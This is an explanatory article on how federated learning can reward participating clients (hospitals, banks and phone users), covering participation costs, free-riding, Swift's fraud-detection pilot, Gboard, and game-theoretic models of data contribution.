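# Rewarding Clients in Federated Learning: Better Models, Ownership, Predictions and Money

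## What federated learning asks of its clients, and why privacy is not a reward

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners, while each owner keeps its own data. The owners, or clients, might be hospitals with scans, banks with fraud records, drug companies with laboratory results, or people with phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a coordinating server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. By 2019, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice recogniser, and researchers had proposed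 it for reinsurance, drug discovery and medical imaging.

Federated learning removes a large objection to working together, since nobody has to hand over patient records or private messages. Somebody still has to decide what each client receives for taking part, which depends first on how much of a burden taking part is.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. A typical round goes like this:

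1. The coordinator picks the clients for the round and sends each of them the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters).
2. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data, which shifts the parameters.
3. Each client sends back its update, meaning the difference between the parameters it received and the ones it ended up with.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

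Clients do not count equally in the average. In the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, Federated Averaging, a client's weight is its share of the training examples. Suppose client k has nₖ examples, the clients in the round have n examples between them, and client k's training ends at the parameters wₖ. The new shared model is then

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Averaging the clients' whole models gives the same result as averaging their updates, because every client started the round from the same parameters.

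Suppose hospital A has 9,000 scans, hospital B has 1,000, and one parameter of their shared model starts at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.60 at A and 0.20 at B. The coordinator weights these values by number of scans and computes 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, so the shared parameter rises even though training on B's scans lowered it. A real model has far more parameters, and the two hospitals would arrive at similar values for many of them, but a small client with unusual patients can easily end up with a shared model that suits other clients' patients better than its own.

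Averaging parameters does not obviously produce a good model, so McMahan and colleagues tested it by training two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average was bad when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full collection of digits than either model alone. The basic promise to a client is a model it could not have trained from its own data alone, without anyone sharing data.

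### Phones and institutions

The two main kinds of federation are cross-silo, which joins a few organisations, and cross-device, which joins a very large number of phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for both.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always | a fraction at any time, often at night |
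| Rounds per client | possibly every round | probably one |
| Can the coordinator address a particular client? | yes | no |

The bottom two rows matter most for reward design. A coordinator that works with twenty named hospitals for a year can keep an account for each, but it has very little to attach a reward to when the client is an anonymous phone that takes part only once.

What taking part demands of phones and organisations also differs. Phones may join only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that their owners notice nothing. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, conclude that a designer can reasonably assume passive clients in the cross-device case, but not when the clients are organisations, which weigh up whether to join. That seems right for computing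 and electricity, but less clearly so for privacy, because phone owners carry a risk there too.

### What a client gives up

Computing is the easiest cost to see. Federated learning moves the work of training from one data centre to the clients. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a UK government guide, lists this as a saving in central computing, but a client such as a hospital then has to pay for the computing it takes on. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders send the jobs while the host pays for the machines. It suggests usage limits or charge-back agreements so that a federation cannot run up costs its host did not want.

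Staff time is probably the larger expense for an institution. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe three years of building a health data network across nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Firewall settings alone took weeks. Every site needed people who could run and debug the jobs, and every model update needed a security review. They conclude that most of the budget has to go to coordination, governance and getting the professions to understand each other. This is a judgement from a single project, with no breakdown of the spending, but other accounts are consistent with it. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* lists on-site IT staff and expert annotators among the practical needs, and says organisers have to win over a site's IT department with incentives before work starts.

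Someone also has to prepare the data. Records from different hospitals use different formats and codes, and Ellrott and colleagues say that cleaning, formatting and checking them often determines how quickly the whole project moves. Economic models of federated learning tend to simplify these costs. For example, *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) describes a cost proportional to the amount of data a client contributes as a natural choice, but acknowledges that collection, preprocessing and privacy make the real cost more complicated. A proportional cost also leaves out fixed costs. A hospital with 500 scans needs much the same firewall and contract as one with 50,000, so joining is most expensive per scan for the smallest clients.

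Negotiating the contract also takes work. Lawyers have to settle who may use the code and the model, what happens when a patient withdraws consent, and what a site keeps if it leaves. Some of these questions are still open. Peltonen and Chomutare say that Europe lacks a legal framework for health data networks that span several countries, and they ask who holds the rights to a model trained on data from six institutions in five countries.

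Some privacy risk also remains, because a client computes its update from private data and the update can carry traces of that data. McMahan and colleagues noted that with a basic text model that records only which words occur, the non-zero entries in an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Updates to larger models are harder to read back, though attacks exist. A client can use differential privacy, adding random noise to what it sends to limit how much the output can reveal about any one record. The limit is a number called the privacy budget, ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and usually a less accurate model. *JSAM* (2026) treats the remaining exposure as a cost for which the coordinator must compensate the client, equal to c × ε, where c is the client's own sensitivity to privacy loss. For a client that cares about privacy at all, this cost reaches zero only at ε =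 0, where the client's messages no longer depend on its data and are therefore useless for training.

Last, a client may give up an advantage over its rivals. Members of a cross-silo federation can be competitors, and Avent and colleagues describe the worry that one firm's data will help another that contributed less but received the same model. A bank with the country's best fraud records could be worse off if every member gets an equal copy, even if its own fraud detection improves.

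### When joining is worth it

A client can set these costs against what it gets. Write V for the value to the client of the shared model, R for any further reward, C for the costs of joining other than privacy, and L for the privacy loss. Write O for the outside option, which is what the client would have if it stayed out, usually a model trained on its own data alone. The client joins only if

V + R − C − L ≥ O

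This is the participation condition. Economists call it individual rationality.

Researchers often use a simpler test of whether a client benefits. Yashwanth and colleagues have a client accept the shared model in a given round only if it is more accurate than the client's local model on test data the client has held back. They deliberately leave out computing and bandwidth costs, so a hospital could get a more accurate model in every round and still be worse off for joining.

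Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, do subtract a cost, which grows with the client's contribution, and they track the condition round by round. In their image-classification simulations, between 79% and 100% of clients still had an accumulated loss at round 200 under an existing payment scheme. Every client starts at a loss because the shared model starts from random parameters, while the outside option is a finished local model. When clients could cut their contributions once their accumulated losses reached a tight limit, training collapsed in 56 of 57 runs, because cutting back saved the clients some cost but did not improve a shared model that was still poor. Meghrazi and colleagues instead announce in advance a grace period during which clients accept losses, and afterwards let each client judge the shared model with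 a final layer fitted to its own data. After the grace period, clients met the condition in 94% to 100% of cases, as long as their data did not differ too much.

The early losses would be somewhat smaller for a hospital in practice than in theory, because it can keep using its own model until the shared one is ready. But it still has to pay staff and cloud bills before it gets any benefit from the shared model.

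### Privacy lowers a cost

Keeping data at home changes one term in the participation condition, and that term is L.

In an invented example, a hospital's own model is worth €100,000 a year to it, and the shared model would be worth €110,000. Joining would cost €25,000 in staff, computing and lawyers. If the hospital had to copy its records to a central database, it would value the privacy loss at €60,000, so joining would leave it with €25,000. Federated learning cuts the privacy loss to €5,000 and leaves the hospital with €80,000. That is much better, but the hospital should still refuse, because staying out is worth €100,000. Even with no privacy loss (L = 0), joining would leave it with €85,000, so a better model or some other reward would have to make up the missing €15,000.

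Now suppose the shared model is worth 140. Pooling the records leaves the hospital with 55 and federated learning leaves it with 110, so it joins. The technology matters because its privacy protection changes the hospital's decision from refusing to accepting. But the hospital joins to get the better model. No client would pay 25 in staff and legal costs for the privacy alone, because a client that stays out already keeps its data in its own building, sends no updates, and has zero privacy loss from the federation.

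Privacy often appears on lists of benefits mostly because people compare federated learning with training on centrally collected data. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, count privacy protection among the method's advantages and expect it to encourage participation in the long run. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also compares federated learning with centralised training. That is the right comparison for an organiser choosing between two ways to build a system. A hospital deciding whether to join, however, can also refuse. Tu and colleagues also say that clients may be reluctant to take part without compensation, because participation uses their resources and risks leaks. Peltonen and Chomutare, after their three years, call privacy preservation "necessary but insufficient".

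The argument that privacy is not a reward fails only to the extent that clients cannot stay out. If a phone company would otherwise upload everything its users type, and the users have no practical way to refuse, federated learning leaves them with more privacy than they would have had. McMahan and colleagues had roughly this alternative in mind, with data logged and used for training centrally. Hospitals, banks and drug companies can generally stay out, so the argument still applies to them.

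### Free riders and the four forms of payment

A client can meet the participation condition without doing any work. A free rider takes the reward while contributing little or nothing. In the crudest version, which *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) calls plain free-riding, the client sends back the model it received. Hospital B in the example above would return 0.50, the coordinator would compute 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59, and B would get the new model. Because B would not train on any scans, it would lose no privacy, and it would give up almost nothing else. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) attributes the temptation to free-ride to the shared model being a public good, which benefits every client regardless of its own effort.

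A coordinator that wants real contributions therefore has to make at least part of what a client gets depend on what it gives. It can pay in four forms:

- A better model: the coordinator gives a more accurate version of the shared model to clients that contribute more.
- Ownership: clients receive a share of the rights to the model, and with it a share of the income or a say in its use.
- Predictions: clients send inputs to the finished model and get answers back, on better terms if they contributed more, without necessarily receiving a copy of the model.
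- Money or credits: the coordinator pays clients in cash, or in credits that they can spend later on services from the federation.

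## Finding out what hospitals, banks and phone users want in return

The right reward depends on the client. A hospital researcher may care more about authorship than money, a bank has to consider what its rivals gain, and many phone owners probably do not know that they are clients. Researchers have designed many reward schemes for federated learning, but there is much less direct evidence of what clients want. Some of it comes from projects' own accounts and press statements, and some from studies of people sharing data in other ways.

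### Hospitals

The usual argument for joining is that a single hospital, especially a small one, sees too few patients. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, Digital Health Discovery Platform's October 2026 description of a Canadian network, makes this argument for precision medicine, which fits treatment to each patient.

In a well-known demonstration during the pandemic, twenty institutions trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, found that its average AUC across the sites, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 16% higher than that of models trained on a single site's data. This gain does not show why the hospitals joined.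 They were also facing a new disease with few past cases of their own to learn from, and hospitals will rarely have a stronger reason to cooperate.

Peltonen and Chomutare cite a review of 612 recent healthcare studies of federated learning, of which only 5.2% involved real clinical applications. That share may be a little low, since a hospital can use a model without publishing anything about it. Still, a hospital that joins a project today can't count on getting a diagnostic tool. It can more reliably expect research benefits: a grant, data on more patients, and a paper with its staff among the authors, as happened with EXAM. The Nordic and Baltic network that Peltonen and Chomutare describe, for example, had funding from Nordic Innovation and aimed to train language models that find medical implants and adverse drug reactions in patient notes.

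Different people in the same hospital also want different things. In the Nordic and Baltic project, clinicians saw a way to reach a broader patient population, lawyers saw a way to distribute liability, and administrators saw a cost centre and a compliance problem. A reward such as authorship pleases the cardiologist but does nothing for the administrator whose budget pays for the engineers, so a hospital could turn down a project that its own researchers badly want.

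Surveys can easily miss administrators. In *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research* (2025), 67 people answered the questions on federated learning, and 52 of them identified as researchers. By profession, 28 were cardiologists, 24 came from computing, engineering, mathematics or data science, and two were radiologists. This sample is a reasonable guide to what researchers think, but a poor guide to whether a finance director would approve the spending.

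*Developing a framework for Swiss outpatient pediatric research network* reports meetings with eight professionals, from residents and general practitioners to trial coordinators, about a research network for children's doctors outside hospitals. The project did not involve federated learning. The professionals hoped for representative data to use with insurers and government, better research and better daily practice. The barriers they named were lack of time, difficulty sharing data, and ethics approval. Federated learning would ease the data-sharing problem but would probably worsen the shortage of time, because each site has to run and check its own training jobs.

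Control over the data seems to matter a good deal too. In the Canadian network, a central hub sees only summary information such as table names, record counts and date ranges. In the organisers' example, a breast cancer researcher in Vancouver finds that hospitals in Montreal and Toronto hold useful records, and must get approval through each hospital's own process before sending any analysis or model to the data. Keeping a veto makes it easier for a hospital to agree to take part. But the hospitals in Montreal and Toronto still have to review requests and maintain software for the Vancouver researcher's study. Co-authorship would be the obvious way to reward them.

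Hospitals compete for patients, staff and grants. But a better scan reader in one hospital is unlikely to draw many patients away from another, so helping a rival probably worries hospitals less than it worries banks. The rivalry between research groups may be sharper, since the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Peltonen and Chomutare also warn that sites with large computing clusters may end up dominating those with a single graphics processor.

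Peltonen and Chomutare propose letting sites join on different terms. Full partners bring data, computing power and a complete range of expertise. Other partners take on selected tasks with help from the full partners, or supply one specific dataset or skill. For a small hospital, that help could be worth more than a slightly better model. Peltonen and Chomutare point to the European Health Data & Evidence Network, which put more than 210 data sources in 30 countries into a common format. They attribute its growth to its investment in training, workshops and shared tools. The growth is some evidence for their view, but nobody has tested whether the investment caused it.

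The safest way to pay a hospital is to cover its costs. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a patient's authorisation before a hospital sells identifiable records, although it lets researchers pay a fee that covers preparing and sending the data. A model update is not a patient record, so a larger payment for training might well be lawful, but a cautious hospital lawyer would probably still prefer a payment that looks like reimbursement. Shares in the model are harder to offer because the partners first have to agree who owns it, and Peltonen and Chomutare doubt that the simple proposals made so far would satisfy the offices that manage hospitals' and universities' inventions.

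### Banks

Banks have a more concrete use for the shared model, which is to catch fraud and money laundering that no single bank can see. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) describes a launderer who splits one large transfer into hundreds of small ones across a dozen banks. Each bank sees a few unremarkable payments, so no alarm goes off. A bigger computer or a better data scientist at one bank would not help much, because the other banks hold the missing information.

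But those other banks are rivals, and a bank with good defences benefits when theirs are weak. According to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), criminals in the UK respond to stronger defences at one institution by moving to institutions with weaker ones, often smaller banks and fintechs.

An invented example shows how this affects the decision to join. Fraudsters try to steal €100 million a year from two banks, A and B. They split their attempts according to how much fraud each bank lets through, so a bank that stops 60% of fraud attracts fewer attempts than one that stops 40%.

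| | A stops | B stops | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federation | 60% | 40% | €16m | €36m |
| A and B share a model | 70% | 70% | €15m | €15m |
| B joins a federation without A | 60% | 70% | €22.9m | €12.9m |

Sharing a model cuts the banks' combined losses from €52 million to €30 million, but almost all of the gain goes to Bank B. Bank A now catches more fraud, but it saves only €1 million because the fraudsters who used to prefer B have come back to A. Bank A should therefore refuse to join if joining costs it €2 million.

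That changes if B can find other partners. Once B has a better model, more of the fraud moves to A, whose losses rise to €22.9 million. Joining would now save A almost €8 million. A's outside option in the participation condition gets worse when its rivals join, so a bank may join a federation that it would have preferred never to exist. The numbers depend on the assumption that fraudsters move freely and never give up, and real ones are slower. But the example suggests a use for money. B saves €21 million when the two cooperate, so it could give A a good reason to join by paying it €5 million, and still be far better off.

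Swift, a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions, has run trials to test whether banks can gain from cooperating. Its *Harnessing AI in the fight against payments fraud* (2024) announced a pilot with ten of these institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Standard Bank. By the time Swift reported results in September 2025, 13 institutions were taking part.

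*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes the design, which follows the usual training round and starts from Swift's own model for spotting unusual payments. The banks train the model on transactions with labels marking past fraud and send their updates to a server that Swift manages. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the operator cannot look into. The banks then get the improved model back to run on their own payments.

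Swift (2025) reported that, in trials with artificial data, a model trained on ten million transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This is encouraging, but Swift's announcement does not give the number of false alarms, and a model that caught twice as much fraud by blocking far more honest payments would not be a clear improvement. Artificial fraud may also be easier to find than real fraud, since someone had to decide in advance what it looks like. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions and more participants, but does not appear to have published its results yet.

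In 2024, Deutsche Bank's representative gave detecting more fraud, cutting operating costs and serving customers better as reasons for joining, and HSBC's gave protecting customers, their data and the bank. In 2025, an executive at the US bank BNY praised Swift for bringing "competitive organizations together behind a greater good". These press-release quotations are decent evidence that a better fraud model is worth something to a bank, but they don't show how much help to a rival the bank would tolerate.

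The design makes it hard to reward the stronger banks more. Dave and Santhanagopalan describe secure aggregation, which combines updates so that the server learns the total without learning which bank contributed what. This protects the banks from Swift and from each other, but Swift could not easily tell that bank A's records were the valuable ones, so A would get the same model as everyone else. Banks collectively own Swift, but a stake in the cooperative isn't a reward for training, because members that never trained the model have one too.

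Banks can also share fraud data without federated learning, and in several countries they do. This makes Panth and Nigam's argument look too strong. They say that privacy law rules out pooling transaction data, since European and Californian rules require a consent that banks could never obtain in practice. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* describes a syndicate, set up by the British firm Jaywing in 2004, in which major banks shared data on fraudulent applications. In Singapore, five banks have begun to pool transaction data to find scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, has spelled out what banks may share to stop scams. A banking lobby group welcomed this but wants Congress to put the protection for such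 sharing into law, which suggests that banks still see some legal risk.

Where banks can legally pool their data, each has a better alternative to federated learning than relying on its own model, so federated learning has to offer more than pooling does. Smaller banks can also buy protection, such as Swift's service that flags suspicious payments. In 2024, Swift began a separate pilot to improve that service using real traffic on its own network, without the banks training any models.

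Banks can accept most kinds of payment. They invoice each other routinely, and commercial banks don't have a concern comparable to hospitals' worry about selling patient data. Competition law is the likely legal difficulty, since authorities are wary of rivals exchanging commercial information. A scheme that is limited to fraud detection and pays through a neutral coordinator such as Swift should be easier to defend than one in which two large banks settle terms privately.

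### Phone users

The best-documented case of phone users as clients is Gboard, Google's keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google uses federated learning to train the models that predict the next word, complete phrases and correct mistakes. Phone users don't compete with one another, so none of them loses when someone else gets better autocorrect.

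Phone users also do not really decide to join. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* states that federated learning is on by default and that users can turn it off at any time. The setting is in the keyboard's privacy options, which users reach through the phone's system and language menus. Google may also ask people who use dictation to donate snippets of their speech, which it stores only if they agree. Even without a donation, it may learn from what is on the phone through federated learning. Google therefore asks permission before a recording leaves the phone, but relies on the default when only an update does. That distinction can be defended, but if a user has never opened the privacy menu, their participation does not show what they want.

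#### A phone may never get the model it helped to train

For a hospital, the improved model is at least part of the reward. For a phone, the link between contributing and getting the improved model is much weaker, because each round's model goes only to the phones that the coordinator picks for the next round. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, point out that a phone may disconnect before the coordinator picks it again, and so never receive an updated model.

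A company can get around this by sending the finished model to everybody who has the app. In an experiment with an English-language Gboard model, for instance, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) tested newly trained models on 3.5 million devices in each group. With this approach, a phone gets the model whether or not it helped train it. Google's help page does not mention payment, or any loss of features for users who opt out. Those users presumably get the same predictions as everyone else. Strictly speaking they are free riders, though it is hard to blame them, since they never asked to take part.

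In the Gboard experiment, the latest round of improvements gave users more privacy, which mostly reduces a privacy risk that the training itself had created. The new system needed a privacy budget about a third as large as the existing model's (0.215 against 0.641 on a scale called zCDP, where smaller values mean more privacy). Typing speed and the rate at which users changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The experiment compared the new model with an earlier production model, not with a keyboard trained some other way, so it doesn't show how much federated learning itself helps with typing.

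The privacy risk to phone users used to be larger. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) showed that an attacker could recover the words a person typed from the training of Gboard's next-word model, and often reconstruct the sentences. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees. These guarantees cover the finished model, but hiding a phone's update from the server takes a further step such as secure aggregation, which Xu and colleagues had used for two of their more than twenty models.

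#### What phone users know, and what they would want

Little research has asked phone users what they think of federated learning. *Caring Without Sharing* (2022), which proposed using it to collect data about cities, noted that little was known about how users would perceive such systems. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had already argued that researchers should explain the technology and check that people understand exactly what their phones send before asking about their preferences. That seems right, because asking people to put a price on a model update is pointless if they think it means sending Google their messages, or sending nothing.

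In a qualitative study, university students, most of them women, discussed federated learning in self-tracking apps. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study, the students liked the privacy features, but trust in the company still mattered a great deal. For non-critical uses, they preferred privacy to accuracy. If other users share this preference, a slightly better keyboard is a weak reward for anyone who thinks that training reduces their privacy. However, one group of students is limited evidence for a general claim.

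Evidence on payment comes from studies where people hand over the data itself. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, researchers asked 6,325 people for their Amazon purchase histories and varied what they offered. Both money and transparency significantly increased the share who agreed. This is stronger evidence than a survey of intentions because participants were deciding whether to share real data. However, it does not show how much to pay people for taking part in federated learning. They might accept less money because their data stays on the phone, or they might not believe that it stays there.

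NIMLAS (2025), a research network at the University of Michigan, reports an experiment in which people read descriptions of a study and rated their willingness to download its app. They were more willing when they had control over the data collection and could review their data before submitting it. They also preferred unconditional incentives to conditional ones. This makes rewards harder to design, because people receive an unconditional payment whether or not they contribute, so it doesn't discourage free riders.

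Paying each phone for its contribution would be difficult because the coordinator often cannot tell one phone from another. Németh and colleagues note that some published schemes still reward phones according to their reputation from earlier rounds, which is impossible if each phone takes part only once. Keeping a record of what each phone did would also create a new privacy risk.

The payments would also be tiny. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* calculates privacy budgets for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, which makes 32.5 million contributions. If Google divided €1 million equally among them, each would earn about three cents, before the cost of sending the money. A flat benefit for everyone who leaves the setting on, such as extra cloud storage, would be more practical, although Google would also be rewarding some people whose phones never train anything.

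### Motives, costs and usable payments

In the table, "documented" means a study, trial or project account reports the point, and "inferred" means it follows from the client's situation or from how the training works.

| Client | Main motive | Main cost | Usable payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Research and access to more patients (documented); better diagnosis at small sites (inferred as a motive, though EXAM documents a gain in accuracy) | Staff time and coordination (documented) | Authorship (documented for EXAM); training and technical help (documented in a European data network); reimbursement of costs (inferred) |
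| Bank | Catching fraud that crosses banks (documented) | Helping rivals (documented as a worry, size unknown) | The improved model (documented in Swift's trials, on artificial data); money from banks that gain more to banks that gain less (inferred) |
| Phone user | Better typing (inferred, since users join by default) | Remaining privacy risk (documented) | A better keyboard for everyone (documented, but not tied to taking part); a flat benefit for leaving the setting on (inferred) |

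## Testing whether the shared model is reward enough

The simplest reward scheme gives every client the same finished model and nothing else. Standard federated averaging works this way, and the coordinator does not have to measure contributions or handle money. The scheme can keep clients in the federation when they already have their data and the data are similar. It often fails when clients have to pay to produce data, or when they would be helping a rival.

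### Two hospitals and one model

Suppose a model trained on m thousand labelled records is worth 100 − 100/m thousand euros to a hospital, and is worthless below one thousand records. Beyond that, more records always help, but each extra thousand adds less than the one before. Hospital A's own staff can label a thousand records for €1,000. Hospital B has to hire specialists and pays €4,000.

A hospital working alone labels records until more would cost more than they add to its model's value. With m thousand records, that value rises at a rate of 100/m² per thousand. Labelling a thousand records costs A 1 and B 4, so A stops at ten thousand records, where 100/m² = 1, and B stops at five thousand, where 100/m² = 4. A's model is worth 90 and cost 10, leaving 80, while B's is worth 80 and cost 20, leaving 60.

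If A and B train a common model and keep labelling as before, both do better. But B can do better still if it stops labelling. A's ten thousand records already produce a model worth 90, and labelling another thousand would add only 0.9 to that value while costing B 4.

| | A's records | B's records | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 10,000 | 5,000 | 80 | 60 |
| Common model, both label as before | 10,000 | 5,000 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
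| Common model, each does what suits it | 10,000 | 0 | 80 | 90 |

If A reacted first and cut its own labelling to five thousand records, B would still stop labelling, because five thousand records are all it would pay for. A would then have to go back up to ten thousand. So the last row is the only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither hospital gains by changing its own amount.

Hospital A ends up with the same model it would have had alone. If joining requires any money or effort from A, even a few days of a lawyer's time, A should stay out, and B then falls back from 90 to 60.

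The hospitals together net 170 in the last row, where B stops labelling, and only 156.7 when both keep labelling, because B's records cost four times as much as A's. The waste comes from A, which labels too few records because it ignores B's benefit when it decides how much to label. This matters little with one other hospital, but if ten hospitals like B used the model, the group would want about 33,000 records and A would still stop at 10,000.

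*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. Each client values accuracy, pays a fixed cost per data point, and decides how much data to produce after the coordinator announces the rules. If every client gets the full benefit of the combined data regardless of what it contributes, almost none contribute any. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding. They suggest that a law forcing self-driving car companies to share their road data could backfire, because each company might send out fewer cars and wait for the others' data.

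Costs strongly affect how much data clients collect, even before anyone shares. In one version of their model, accuracy is a − 2√(k/m), where a is the best achievable accuracy, k is the difficulty of the task and m is the number of data points. A client working alone at a cost of c per point collects k^(1/3) × c^(−2/3) points, so a client with eight times the cost collects a quarter as much data. Their remedy is to give less accurate models to clients that contribute less.

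The same arithmetic shows when a common model is enough. Suppose A and B have already paid to label their records, because they needed the labels for ordinary patient care years ago. Pooling ten thousand and five thousand records raises the value of A's model from 90 to 93.3 and of B's from 80 to 93.3. Both should join if joining costs each less than 3.3. Many hospitals and banks are closer to this case than to the first one, because they collect data in the course of their work. But somebody usually has to clean or label that data, and free-riding can return at that step.

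A shared model can also be enough reward when no client could profitably do the task alone. Suppose both hospitals pay 30 per thousand records, perhaps because each label needs a biopsy, and either would lose money on its own. If each supplies about 913 records, they share a model worth about 45 to each, and each nets about 18. Neither gains by stopping, because the other's 913 records are too few for a useful model. But each would also stay out if it expected the other to, so the coordinator has to get both to commit.

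### Groups of clients with different data

So far every record has been equally useful to both hospitals. In practice one hospital may treat older patients or use a different scanner. A shared model then reduces the random error from having little data, but it also biases each client's model towards other clients' patients.

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) calculate when the benefit outweighs the harm. In their simplest case, each client estimates an average for its own patients, such as the effect of a procedure. If a client works alone, its expected squared error is the noise in one measurement divided by its number of samples. Donahue and Kleinberg set the noise at 10 and the variance of the true averages between clients at 1. The table gives the expected errors of clients a, b and c, where lower is better.

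| Samples held by a, b, c | All separate | a and b together, c alone | All together | Stable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | All together |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 | a and b together |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | All separate |

When all clients have the same number of samples, they all want to be in one group until each has enough data to do better alone. That happens once the number of samples per client exceeds the noise divided by the variance between clients, which is ten here.

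The middle row is more surprising because the two small clients do slightly better without the large client, c. The average weights clients by how much data they have, so a model that includes c mostly reflects c's patients. Client c would prefer to team up with just one small client, which would cut its error to 0.39, but that client would then leave to join the other small one.

Personalisation makes larger groups more stable. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three clients that have 30 samples each and one that has 300. If each client can blend the shared model with its own, all four do better together than alone, although the three small clients would do slightly better as a trio (an error of 0.278, against 0.280 in the full group). If each client can choose a separate weight for every other client's model, all four prefer the full group. Choosing these weights requires clients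 to see each other's models, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

In that example, even the most flexible scheme cuts the large client's error only from 0.0333 to 0.0325, or about 2%. Donahue and Kleinberg don't include a cost of joining, and almost any real cost would outweigh a gain this small.

Their clients also have fixed amounts of data. Blum and co-authors instead studied clients that choose how much to contribute. According to *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, each client in their set-up supplies as little data as it can while still reaching a minimum payoff, and an equilibrium may not exist.

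An invented case shows how that can happen. A coordinator starts with a model trained on public data, which is good enough for hospital B but not for hospital A. Each hospital can supply one batch of records or none. B's batch would make the model good enough for A. A's batch would pull the model away from B's patients unless B supplied its own batch too. So A supplies its batch, and B responds with its own. A then no longer needs to contribute and stops, so B stops too, and A has to start again. Because contributions would never settle, the coordinator would need a contract that fixes them.

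### Why a rival may hold data back

Suppose A and B are companies selling similar products, and A has ten thousand records while B has five thousand. The common model is worth 3.3 more to A than its own model, and 13.3 more to B. If A loses 30 cents of profit for every euro that B gains, it loses 4 by helping B, which is more than the 3.3 it gains, so it should refuse. A would break even if it lost 25 cents per euro. The company with more data tends to be more reluctant because it gains less from the common model and gives its rival more help. As with the banks in the earlier fraud example, A's refusal could still backfire if B finds other partners.

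A could also join and quietly use only some of its records, then train the shared model further at home on the rest. If this works about as well as including them from the start, every record A contributes improves only B's model. A client with no rivals would be indifferent, apart from the work of preparing the data, but a competitor has a reason to hold records back. B can reason in the same way, so the shared model may end up being trained on very little data.

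MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Federated Machine Learning to Overcome the AI Scale Disadvantage* describes a milder version, in which companies fail to use all their relevant data or don't invest in the systems needed to prepare it. It recommends a contract that specifies the quantity and coverage of each partner's data, and choosing indirect competitors where possible, such as companies that sell in different countries. That seems sensible, but quantity is much easier to enforce by contract than quality, so a company could meet its quota with its least valuable records.

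### Training methods that respond to clients' choices

Two methods from 2026 make each client's decision to participate part of the training itself, without paying anyone. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging* introduces the first, IncentFedAvg, which keeps the usual training round but lets clients change how much data they use as training goes on. Each client chooses an amount of data and trains on a random sample of that size, and the coordinator tells it how much the others are using. The client then works out what slightly more data would add to its payoff and its cost, and raises or lowers its amount accordingly. The new amount becomes its weight in the average.

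If Nᵢ is client i's amount and s is a small step, the adjustment is

new Nᵢ = Nᵢ + s × (marginal payoff − marginal cost)

within a minimum and maximum for each client. When the payoffs and costs allow only one equilibrium, and under some further technical conditions, the paper proves that the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the amounts did settle. In one digit test, five clients could supply up to 60,000 examples between them. Three went to their maximum within roughly 1,000 rounds and two fell to zero, which left 46,000.

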